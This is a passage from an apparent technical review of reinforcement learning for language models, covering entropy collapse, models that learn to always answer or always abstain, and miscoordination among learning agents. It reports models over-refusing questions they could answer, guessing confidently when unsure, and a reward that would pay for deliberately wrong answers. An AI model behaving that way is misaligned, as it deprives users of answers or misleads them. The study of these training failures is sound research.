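| 2 | +0.75 | −0.125 | +0.375 | Collapses |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Falls slowly |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | −0.5 | −0.75 | Rises |

Giving extra weight to successful attempts makes a language model more likely to repeat them. Decugis and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of correct attempts were 2.4 to 4.4 times as strongly correlated with each other as those of failed attempts. Rewarding successes therefore keeps pushing the model in the same few directions until it repeats a handful of solutions. This resembles committal behaviour in bandits, where a low baseline reinforces whatever action the agent happens to take.

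Extra weight on failures also makes the model more random without teaching it what separates a right answer from a wrong one. When an update lowers the probability of one token, the lost probability goes to the others, including tokens the model never writes. With balanced advantages, the upward and downward pushes on those unused tokens cancel. When failures outweigh successes, the unused tokens get a small net push upwards. In plain gradient descent this would hardly matter, because the push is proportional to a token's probability, which is very low for unused tokens. But Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the steps so that small, consistent pushes move a parameter about as far as large ones. Decugis and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of Adam, that all the unused tokens then rise together, whatever the problem was.

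### What the FADE experiments found

The main experiments used two models, one with 7 billion parameters (7B) and one with 32 billion (32B). The 7B model had already learned to reason by imitating another model's worked solutions. Both models trained on competitive programming problems from a pool of 25,000 and received a reward of 1 if their code passed the tests. The 7B model made 16 attempts per problem and the 32B model made 8.

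The smaller model needed more weight on failures. Its runs used a δ of 0.3 or 0.5, which made failures count two to three times as much as in the balanced update. The 32B run used 0.8. Decugis and colleagues explain that a small model's successes depend on a few brittle patterns, so reinforcing them causes collapse sooner. They recommend starting with balanced weights and favouring failures only if entropy collapses.

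The parameter changes fit their account of what happens when failures are weighted too heavily. With δ at 0.3, about 97 per cent of the change in the 7B model was in its output layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities. Under balanced training, the share was below 10 per cent. They interpret this as the model undoing useful features from its earlier training.

Performance suffered less than that description suggests. With δ at 0.5, pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 454 programming problems, was 60.5 per cent, compared with 62.5 for balanced training. On AIME 2024 the same model had a higher pass@1 than the balanced one, 43.1 per cent against 37.9, although each figure has a standard deviation of about 5. One run with a high entropy target ended with a similarly concentrated weight change and still had the best pass@1 on AIME 2025. The concentration is therefore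 a sign that training weighted failures heavily, but it does not prove that the model was damaged.

Pass@k depended more clearly on which problems the model learns from. In the balanced update, both masses are p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem, so they are largest for problems it solves half the time. When most problems are harder than that, the easier ones improve fastest. Multiplying the advantages by another factor of 1 − p, a setting called Power α = 2, moves the peak to problems solved one time in three. A problem solved one time in ten then gets 55 per cent of the peak weight, up from 36 per cent.

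The same pattern appeared when a 35B model learned to fix software bugs. The share of problems left unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as k^(−b). Before training, b was 0.39, so doubling the number of attempts removed about 24 per cent of the remaining failures. After Dr. GRPO, b was 0.34 and a doubling removed about 21 per cent. Training with power α = 2 kept b at 0.39. Under Dr. GRPO, the share of groups in which all eight attempts failed stopped shrinking after step 200, at about 24 per cent.

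FADE, the method the paper is named after, adjusts both settings during training. It moves the peak to the model's current average solve rate and lowers δ from 1 towards 0.3 as entropy falls below a target. The 7B model scored as follows on LiveCodeBench v6:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@10 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 42.3 | 52.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
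| More weight on failures (δ = 0.5) | 35.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| More weight on hard problems (Power α = 2) | 40.3 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 58.0 | 68.2 |

Decugis and colleagues report that FADE beats the best fixed settings at every pass@k. This holds on this benchmark, but on the older LiveCodeBench v5 the 7B model did very slightly better with Power α = 2 at all three values of k. Ordinary training also raised pass@100 by ten points here, so the loss of variety is relative to what better weights could achieve, not to the model before training.

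Across the runs, higher entropy went with less varied output. Entropy followed the ratio of the weight on each success to the weight on each failure. This fits the paper's account of failures, since randomness spread over tokens the model never uses does not produce new solutions.

### Training on one sign only

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the extremes of the imbalance by training a 7B mathematics model on about 17,000 problems. One run used only tokens with positive advantages, and another used only tokens with negative advantages. In other runs, they changed the clipping limits, which cap how far an update can move a token's probability. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks.

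| Training | Final entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, both signs | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Upper limit raised from 1.2 to 1.28 | 0.54 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower limit reduced from 0.8 to 0.72 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower limit raised from 0.8 to 0.88 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
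| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |

Training on successes alone doubled pass@1 but left pass@64 slightly below the untrained model's. The model became much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but gained nothing on the rest.

Training on failures alone kept pass@64 high in mathematics but did worse on other tasks. On programming problems, it left pass@1 at 3.6 per cent, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 12.4. On a test of following instructions, it lowered pass@64 from 80.5 to 62.1 per cent, while GRPO lowered it to 70.4. These results independently support the idea that heavy weight on failures can erase useful behaviour, though pass@1 on the instruction test rose.

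These results come from single runs on small benchmarks. AIME has 30 problems a year, so solving one more raises the five-benchmark average by 0.7 points. The six-point spread in pass@64 is less likely to be noise than the three-point spread in pass@1.

Jin and colleagues also found that variety followed entropy closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This seems to contradict Decugis and colleagues, but the two studies measured variety differently. Jin and colleagues counted distinct word sequences in the responses at successive points in training, whereas Decugis and colleagues used pass@100. A more random model will almost always word its answers in more ways, but it does not necessarily find more ways to reach a correct answer. In Jin and colleagues' results, GRPO with one update per batch instead of four had an entropy of 0.12 and reached a pass@64 of 74.4, slightly higher than that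 of the failures-only model, which had seven times the entropy.

### Which tokens lower entropy

Rewarding a success does not always lower entropy. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work out the effect of each token. If the model writes a token of probability p and the attempt has advantage A, a small update changes the entropy H at that position in proportion to −A × Φ(p), where

Φ(p) = p(ln p + H) − S

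and S is the sum of π²(ln π + H) over all tokens, with π the probability of each. Take a position where three tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

| Token's probability | Entropy change if rewarded (A = +1) | Entropy change if penalised (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.14 | +0.14 |
| 20% | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| 10% | +0.32 | −0.32 |

Rewarding the common token sharpens the distribution, and rewarding a rare one spreads it out. Penalties have the opposite effects. If every token got the same advantage, the effects would cancel exactly, because the model writes the common token much more often.

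Entropy falls in training because advantages differ between the tokens the model could choose. In this example, the average effect on entropy is −0.10 if only the 70 per cent token leads to a right answer, and +0.03 if only the 10 per cent token does. A model that already tends to be right therefore loses entropy as it learns. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a rare step that led to the answer by a new route gets no more credit than the routine wording around it.

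Luo and colleagues calculate that in long attempts the opposing effects nearly cancel, so a slight change of weights can reverse the trend. Their method, STARE, multiplies the advantages of the most surprising 10 per cent of tokens in successful attempts by 1.1 whenever entropy is below 0.3. In tests without the entropy condition, a factor of 1.01 slowed the fall in entropy, factors of 1.05 and above made it grow, and factors of 2 and above made training diverge.

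A 7B mathematics model trained for 5,000 steps with an improved version of GRPO lost nearly all its entropy in the first 1,000 steps, and its AIME accuracy stopped rising at about the same time. With STARE, accuracy kept rising until the end of training and reached 44.2 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 37.1 per cent for the improved GRPO. Pass@32 was also higher throughout. Luo and colleagues took many of their other comparison scores from earlier papers with different training set-ups, so the comparison with their own GRPO runs is the most informative.

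### Clipping and rounding

Many training systems make several updates from one batch of attempts. To keep the model from changing too much, they track the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1.2 in a successful attempt or falls below 0.8 in a failed one.

The same limits apply to every token, but the upper one mostly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1 per cent reaches it at 1.2 per cent, while a token at 90 per cent can never reach it because that would require a probability of 108 per cent. Clipping therefore blocks many of the updates that would raise entropy, so a published method called DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28. In Jin and colleagues' runs, that change raised the final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. Reducing the lower limit let training push rare tokens in failed attempts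 down further, and pass@64 fell.

In *BAPO*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when models trained on attempts from older versions of themselves. A higher upper limit improved performance and slowed the loss of entropy, while a looser lower limit made both worse. They also found that tokens from failed attempts outnumbered those from successes and contributed more to the update, partly because models write longer answers to hard questions.

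Entropy fell in these runs even though failures dominated, which looks inconsistent with the FADE results. Luo and colleagues' analysis suggests an explanation. Penalising a rare token lowers entropy, and clipping had removed many of the rewards for rare tokens that would have raised it. If so, the total weight on failures is a poor predictor of whether entropy will rise or fall.

Rounding can unintentionally shift the limits. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, point out that common software rounds the logarithms of the probabilities to a coarse 16-bit format before computing the ratio. Rounding errors of +0.1 and −0.1 in the logarithm cancel, but they multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average slightly more than 1. The ratio therefore reaches the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. When Petrenko and colleagues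 removed this rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy under DAPO rose on a task where it had previously collapsed. They suggest that some collapses in earlier work may have been artefacts of this kind.

### When the sampler differs from the model

The cancellation in the three-token example depends on the model sampling each token with exactly the probability it assigns to that token. Many systems break this condition by never sampling the least likely tokens, or by sampling at a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the choices are.

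Suppose the sampler never draws the 10 per cent token, so it picks the other two with probabilities of 78 and 22 per cent. Adding 1 to every advantage now changes entropy by 0.78 × (−0.14) + 0.22 × 0.33, or about −0.04, and subtracting 1 raises it by the same amount. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) proves the general rule that if the sampler favours likely tokens more than the model does, adding a constant to every advantage lowers entropy and subtracting one raises it. Both effects are reversed if the sampler is flatter than the model.

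GRPO can contain such a constant even though its advantages add up to zero within a group, because many systems average the update over tokens and failures are often longer. If a success has 500 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a failure has 1,500 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a 2B model by changing only how training treated answers that ran past the length limit. Counting them as failures raised entropy, and leaving them out of the update lowered it. The two rules' effects on entropy differed by about 0.021 nats per step when the sampler dropped unlikely tokens, and by almost nothing when it sampled from the model's exact distribution. At a temperature of 1.2, which makes the sampling distribution flatter than the model's, leaving these answers out led to higher entropy than counting them as failures.

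The drift can ruin a model. When the sampler dropped unlikely tokens and overlong answers counted as failures, entropy rose sharply and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8 per cent to zero in 50 steps. Setting the average advantage to zero only delayed this rise by 17 or 18 steps, because failed answers contain more positions where the model is uncertain, and the mismatch between its probabilities and the sampler's is larger there. Computing the model's probabilities over only the tokens the sampler could draw removed the mismatch, and accuracy was 69.2 per cent at step 100. The usual correction, which reweights each token by the ratio of its two probabilities, removed only 2 per cent of the difference between the two rules.

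At a solve rate of 0.3, setting δ to 0.5 is equivalent to rescaling a balanced update and subtracting a constant 0.21 from every advantage. Decugis and colleagues attribute the resulting rise in entropy to Adam. Wang and colleagues' results raise a question about this explanation, because they also used a form of Adam but found that a constant shift had almost no effect under exact sampling.

Both findings could be right. The exact-sampling test lasted 15 steps, and its margin of error allows a drift of roughly 0.6 nats per 1,000 steps for a shift of that size. The FADE runs lasted tens of thousands of steps, long enough for a slow drift to add up. They also trained the model on attempts up to 30 updates old, which is itself a mismatch. A long run with fresh, exactly sampled attempts would help separate the two causes.

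Sampler mismatch cannot be the whole cause of collapse. In training, Luo and colleagues dropped no tokens, left the temperature at 1 and made one update per batch, yet entropy under GRPO still fell almost to zero.

### Is low entropy the harm or a symptom?

Petrenko and colleagues argue that low entropy is itself harmful because it stops the model from exploring. They trained 8B and 32B models on AIME-style problems and on AppWorld, where a model completes tasks by operating simulated apps. Runs with more entropy over all of training ended with higher test accuracy, particularly on AppWorld, but differences in entropy only in the last steps hardly mattered.

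Their strongest evidence comes from training the 8B model on one task and then on the other. Models that had lost their entropy under GRPO learned the new task much worse than models that had kept it, in both task orders, averaged over three runs. Low entropy at the end of training may therefore make further training less effective, even if it does no harm to a finished model.

Decugis and colleagues use entropy to gauge whether a run is stable, and found that it did not predict variety or speed of learning. Jin and colleagues' results also count against a simple link between entropy and pass@1. One of their methods ended with an entropy of 0.017 and one of the highest pass@1 scores of all their runs, 45.5 per cent. During training, the correlation between entropy and pass@1 ranged from +0.63 on the instruction test to −0.89 on programming.

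Pass@k helps to explain why the studies disagree. Among the versions of the 7B model that Jin and colleagues trained, pass@1 in mathematics varied only from 41 to 46 per cent, while pass@64 varied from 68 to 76 per cent. Low entropy will seem to do little harm if a study measures only pass@1, because most of the loss is on problems the model now solves rarely or never. Low entropy was also associated with overconfidence, which neither measure captures. The model gave higher probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

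These results don't isolate entropy as the cause, because nearly every method that preserves it also changes which attempts or tokens the model learns from. Petrenko and colleagues' best AppWorld score came from a method that had no entropy control and made each update from fresh attempts. Most plausibly, low entropy does harm when it comes early, while the model still has problems to learn, because its attempts become too alike to include a rare success. Raising entropy beyond the level needed to keep finding those successes brings no clear benefit, and Wang and colleagues' failed runs show that too much can be destructive.

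### What the proposed controls change

The controls act at different points in the update.

| Control | What it changes | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| FADE | Weights of problems and of failed attempts | Average solve rate and entropy |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting (Jin and colleagues) | Weight of all tokens with positive advantages | Entropy, in one version |
| STARE | Weight of the most surprising tokens in successes | Entropy |
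| REPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Advantage of each token, according to its probability | Entropy |
| ADAPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Upper clipping limit | Entropy |
| BAPO | Both clipping limits | Successes' share of the update |
| Matching the model to the sampler (Wang and colleagues) | Probabilities used in the update | Nothing; it removes a cause |

REPO subtracts from each token's advantage a multiple of how far its log-probability is above average. A rare token therefore gets more credit in a success and less blame in a failure. The multiple doubles when entropy is below its starting level and halves when entropy is above it. REPO is more selective than lowering the weight of every success, which also slows the learning of routine steps that the model should repeat.

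Changing the clipping limits has an effect only when training makes several updates per batch or uses old attempts. With one update from fresh attempts, every ratio is close to 1 and no token reaches a limit. If the sampler drops tokens, the natural first step is to match the model to the sampler, because an entropy controller would otherwise work against a drift that the training system itself creates.

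No study has compared all these methods on the same model and data. Reported gains in pass@1 are less than one point for Positive-Advantage Reweighting on the five mathematics benchmarks, seven points for STARE on AIME 2024, and nearly nine points for matching a 9B model to its sampler. These gains cannot be used to rank the methods because the runs differ in length, data and baseline.

Most of the controls have no direct effect when every attempt at a problem fails, because they rescale an advantage that is already zero. They can help only by keeping the model's attempts varied enough that a later one succeeds.

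## When language models learn always to abstain or never to

A language model that doesn't know the answer to a factual question can reply "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. Ideally it would do so only when its answer would probably be wrong. But reinforcement learning can teach it to answer every question, even when it can only guess, or to decline even questions it would get right.

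### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −λ, and "I don't know" 0. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering. This is more than zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ)

This abstention threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.75 when λ is 3 and 0.9 when λ is 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. A model that always guesses after training with no penalty is in a reward-optimal trap.

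Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. If two models know the same facts and only one of them guesses when unsure, the guesser scores higher on all nine. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state a confidence target t in each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for an error, which makes t the threshold. (For t = 0.75 they list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

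Training experiments show the same incentive. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models with a reward that treated abstentions like errors, and abstention quickly fell almost to zero. This happened because group-relative advantages compare each response's reward with the mean of its group. If a group contains a correct answer, abstaining scores below the mean and becomes less likely. If it contains only errors and abstentions, all the rewards are equal and nothing changes, so the reward never makes abstention more likely.

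Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that maladaptive behaviour can outlast the reward that caused it. They first trained a model to always answer, then switched to a reward that favoured abstaining on questions it could not solve. The model still answered everything and got 44.5 per cent of the questions wrong. The reward-optimal trap had become a learning trap, because the model no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce.

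### How a sensible penalty can silence a model

Adding a penalty for errors corrects the incentive, but it can also make the model abstain too often. Suppose λ is 1 and a model attempts a hard question four times, answering wrongly three times and abstaining once. The abstention scores above the group mean and becomes more likely, which is right for this question. But "I don't know" can be a response to any question, unlike a correct answer, so training on hard questions can also teach the model to abstain on easy ones.

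Gao and colleagues call the result the "abstention trap", which is related to the inaction trap. Early in training, most of the groups that affected abstention contained only errors and abstentions, so these groups reinforced abstaining. When each training batch had 64 questions, the model soon abstained on every question. All rewards were then zero, so learning stopped.

This can happen under a rule that is correct in theory. Suppose, for example, that λ is 1 and a model has 20 per cent accuracy on four fifths of its questions and 95 per cent on the rest.

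| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −0.30 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Answer only the questions it knows | +0.18 |

If the model can tell the two kinds of question apart, it can learn the third policy. If it has only one general tendency to answer, the hard questions outweigh the easy ones and the model becomes less likely to answer either kind.

### The collapse law

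*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, from August 2026, works out how fast this happens. Let the model answer with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts v. In the example, the average reward is −0.30P, and its gradient with respect to v is

−0.30 × P(1 − P)

The gradient approaches zero as P does. If v follows this gradient, P eventually shrinks like 1/(0.30t), where t is training time, and the average reward approaches zero like −1/t. A developer watching the reward sees it improve steadily, from about −0.01 at t = 100 to about −0.001 at t = 1,000, while the model stops answering.

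The paper uses a less crude model, which multiplies a confidence signal by a learned gain and adds an offset shared by all questions. This model could in principle separate known questions from unknown ones, but the hard questions push the offset down before the gain has grown enough to keep the model answering the easy ones. The paper proves that, under conditions developers can check in their training logs, the average reward still rises towards zero during this phase, with the gap shrinking roughly as 1/t. The model can eventually recover, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the gain it needs.

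Three conditions are necessary for the collapse in the class of models the paper analyses:

- Answering every question loses reward on average.
- The questions share a confidence signal of limited range. A model with a separate setting for each question would learn approximately the right threshold.
- Abstaining is an action that the model chooses during training.

### Why the KL penalty does not pull the model back

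The KL penalty, which ties a model to its original version, should resist such a collapse. For the choice between answering and abstaining, its gradient is

β × P(1 − P) × (v − v₀)

where β is the penalty's weight and v₀ the original value of v. It contains the same factor P(1 − P) as the reward gradient, so both fade together as the model stops answering.

Suppose the model originally answered 88 per cent of questions, so v₀ is about 2, and β is 0.01. The two forces in the example balance only when v has fallen by 0.30/0.01 = 30, to about −28. At that point the model answers fewer than one question in a trillion.

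The penalty is also too small to prevent complete abstention, which has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, from the original behaviour. At this weight, that gives a penalty of 0.02, while abstaining avoids the 0.26 that the original model was losing per question. In this example β would have to exceed about 0.12 to make complete abstention worse than the starting point, but the paper gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. An entropy bonus fades in the same way. A KL penalty computed in the opposite direction would not, because it grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero.

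### How group comparisons erase the penalty

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, can also cancel the difference in size between the penalty and the reward. Suppose λ is 9 and seven of eight attempts abstain. If the eighth is wrong, its reward is −9 and its advantage is −2.65. If it is right, its reward is +1 and its advantage is +2.65. Training then encourages answers that are more than 50 per cent likely to be right, although the threshold set by λ is 90 per cent.

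The size of the penalty also stops mattering at the other extreme, when every attempt in a group is an answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), who use a rescaled version of the same rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, point out that a larger penalty then lowers every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean cancels the change. The penalty's size affects the update only when the group contains both answers and abstentions.

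Some training systems discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new groups. This makes each update more useful but requires more attempts. The August paper proves that the expected push from the reward per attempt stays the same, so the collapse takes as many attempts as it would without discarding.

### Testing the collapse

The August paper's main test used a 1.5-billion-parameter model with λ at 4.5, which puts the threshold at 0.82. The model was right 15 to 35 per cent of the time on four fifths of the training questions, and at least 90 per cent of the time on the rest. Its first token had to be either a refusal or a signal that it would answer.

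On 500 separate questions that the model could answer reliably, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 1 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer them, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge.

A control removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty was almost zero, as the theory predicts.

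A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly, kept abstaining for about 6,000 updates and then recovered. A developer who stopped the run after 5,000 updates would have had little reason to expect the recovery.

These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but the researchers chose questions that made answering everything unprofitable. They also reduced refusal to a single token and have not tested free-text refusals. The evidence for the 1/t rate comes from simulations and from training a four-parameter gate on top of a fixed model, not from the full-model runs.

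### Moving the decision out of training

The paper's repair is to make the model answer every question in training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer applies the threshold only when the model is in use. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards the model for reporting confidence that matches its accuracy. On its own, it would also reward the model for getting hard questions wrong on purpose. A model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence receives 0.79 on average from that term, but one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence receives 1. Adding a reward for correct answers, weighted by α = 2, raises the first model's total to 1.39 and leaves the second's at 1. The paper proves that α must be above 1 for higher accuracy always to increase the reward.

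Only 47 per cent of the questions the small model knew well cleared the threshold before training, compared with about 80 per cent afterwards. Accuracy also rose. The single 7-billion-parameter run reached 98 per cent. These tests used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they do not show that a model would state its confidence reliably in words.

Other work supports keeping the decision separate. Terven and colleagues used twelve reinforcement learning runs to train a 14-billion-parameter model to abstain. They also trained a separate selector to decide which of the original model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9 per cent of the questions, and 14.5 per cent of those answers were wrong. A threshold on the original model's calibrated confidence released answers to 20.2 per cent, and 23 per cent of those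 were wrong.

Their reinforcement learning runs ended with average scores close to zero, which a model could also earn by never answering, yet these models still answered between 28 and 46 per cent of the questions. The original model had been right on only 57 per cent of the questions it attempted, too few for answering everything to score better than abstaining at the thresholds tested. The first condition for collapse therefore probably held in training, but the models did not stop answering altogether within 252 updates.

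A separate selector has limits too. Terven and colleagues calibrated theirs on only one set of questions. On a second set it scored slightly below zero, so abstaining on every question would have been better.

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use a small probe to estimate, while the model is still writing, the chance that its final answer will be right. They stop the attempt if that chance falls below a threshold. On olympiad problems, where one small model was right 16 per cent of the time, the answers it was allowed to finish were right 64 per cent of the time. This required stopping 90 per cent of attempts, but other methods that stopped as many reached only 34 per cent accuracy.

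### Three-valued rewards that worked

Wei and colleagues' main method uses the kind of rule that the August paper warns about, with λ = 1, but their models did not learn to always abstain. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a question-answering benchmark where it could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
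| Reward for right answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward more than halved errors and raised the share of right answers. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which move the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 and 0.75 respectively. They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but an abstention also counts as zero in their measure of truthfulness, which is right answers minus wrong ones. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 scores 51.6 points and the model trained with zero scores 49.2.

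*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to abstain to the difficulty of the question. It computes the usual advantages from the three-valued reward, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of right answers among the attempts in the group that did not abstain. If one in six of those attempts is right, the advantage of each abstention rises by 0.67, and if five in six are right, it falls by 0.67.

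Pan and colleagues first put this term into the reward itself. On hard questions, that raised the group mean and so weakened the signal from rare correct answers, and average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Adding the term after normalisation avoids this. The expression 1 − 2p̂ still changes sign at 0.5, although they present TIAR as an escape from that fixed threshold. TIAR instead changes how strongly the model learns to abstain on either side of it.

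TIAR scored better than the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, using a measure that penalises both missed and unwarranted abstentions. Average accuracy was almost the same. Winning on 17 datasets is weak evidence of an improvement, since a fair coin would land heads at least 17 times in 31 tosses about 36 per cent of the time. Each result comes from a single training run of 20 updates. Performance collapsed when the adjustment was multiplied by 0.3, but not by 0, 0.5 or 1, which suggests that training was unstable.

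### Can both results be right?

The August paper offers three possible explanations for these successes. Both methods use λ = 1, so it does no harm that group normalisation turns any penalty into 1 when answers are rare. Their training questions may have been easy enough for answering everything to be worthwhile, especially with retrieved documents. A rising reward in a short run may also be an early stage of collapse.

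The second explanation fits the table, because the untrained model was already right more often than wrong. It may not explain Wei and colleagues' results without documents, where a Qwen model answered 30.6 per cent of questions correctly and 48.1 per cent incorrectly before training. After training, it answered 24.9 per cent correctly and 8.7 per cent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. If it also trained without documents, it would have lost reward by answering every question, yet it still answered a third of them. The third explanation does not fit this case either, because the model's score was well above zero, and a collapsing model's score approaches zero from below.

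Gao and colleagues saw complete collapse with λ = 1, on questions that the untrained models got wrong more often than right, so this penalty does not by itself prevent collapse. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy. A lower expected reward for answering than for abstaining therefore looks like a warning sign, but whether a model collapses also depends on how well it can separate questions it can answer from those it can't, and on the details of training.

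A high abstention rate does not prove that a model is trapped, because abstaining often can earn more reward than answering often. Gao and colleagues' Qwen model, trained with the three-valued reward, abstained on 83 per cent of questions, got 11.9 per cent right and got 5.1 per cent wrong. The model trained with their own method, KARL, answered more questions, getting 26.3 per cent right and 24.2 per cent wrong. Under the three-valued reward, which subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage right, the KARL model scores 2.1 points and the model that abstained more scores 6.8.

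KARL rewards abstention only if none of the group's attempts at a question is right. If even one is right, it penalises abstaining as heavily as an error. This protects correct answers that the model seldom produces, but it also encourages the model to answer questions it usually gets wrong. In the first stage of training, KARL rewards only right answers on half the questions, so that the model does not learn to abstain on everything before it has learned what it can answer.

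### What each extreme costs

Whether it is worse to abstain or to answer wrongly depends on how the model is used. The next table gives Gao and colleagues' results for a Llama model on factual questions, including its score per 100 questions when a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right answer adds, and when it subtracts twice as many.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
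|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | −16.6 | −71.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0 | 12.6 | −31.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | 11.9 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | 9.3 |

The model that always answers is the best of these only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, as might be true for someone who checks every answer anyway. KARL is best when the harm is between about half and 1.5 times the good, and the three-valued reward is best from 1.5 to about 3 times. If errors do more harm than that, as they might in medicine, a deployer would do better to give no answers at all than to use any of these models without a further filter.

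Unwarranted refusals can do just as much harm. Wei and colleagues tested a model that had learned from worked examples to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. On school mathematics problems, it abstained 91.3 per cent of the time and its accuracy was 2.4 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the model without this training. Its error rate was only 6.4 per cent, so a deployer who monitored errors alone would have thought the training had improved the model. Making the model answer a sample of the questions it declined, as in the August paper, shows how many it could have answered correctly.

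## How the risk of miscoordination keeps groups of agents on a poor joint policy

When several agents learn together, the reward for an action depends on what the others do. Their combined policies form a joint policy. A group can settle on a poor one even if all its members receive the same reward and so have no conflict of interest. This happens when the best action is rewarded only if everyone takes it and penalised if one agent tries it alone.

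### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the standard example. Two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions each, and both receive the reward that a table lists for that pair of actions. They don't know the table and have to learn from their rewards.

| | Column agent: first | Column agent: second | Column agent: third |
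|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent: first | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row agent: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

At the start both agents act more or less at random, so the row agent's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or −6.3, its second −5.7 and its third +1.7. The column agent's actions average −6.3, −7.7 and +3.7. Both agents therefore come to prefer their third action, and they earn 5 instead of 11.

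As exploration fades, the agents improve a little. While the column agent keeps playing its third action, the row agent can earn 6 by switching to its second. The column agent can then earn 7 by switching to its second as well. Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners followed this path and stayed at 7, a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can earn more by changing its own action alone. If only one of them then tries its first action, both lose 30.

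As in the hot stove effect, each agent avoids an action that has gone badly, but here trying it again helps only if the partner changes too. If the partner plays its other actions equally often, the first action is the row agent's best choice only when the column agent plays its own first action more than 61 per cent of the time. For the column agent's first action to be its best choice, the row agent must play its own first action more than 65 per cent of the time.

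The pair is in a learning trap, because a payoff of 11 is available under the written reward. Each agent has already found the best reply to the other, so replacing one of them with a better learner would change nothing. Researchers call the drift towards safe joint policies relative overgeneralisation, and the climbing game remains a standard test of it, as in *QSIM* (2026). *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds a version in which separate agents control the joints of a simulated running robot. High speeds earn a reward, middling speeds incur a harsh penalty and very low speeds incur a moderate penalty, so the agents may settle for moving very slowly.

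### Why more exploration can strengthen the trap

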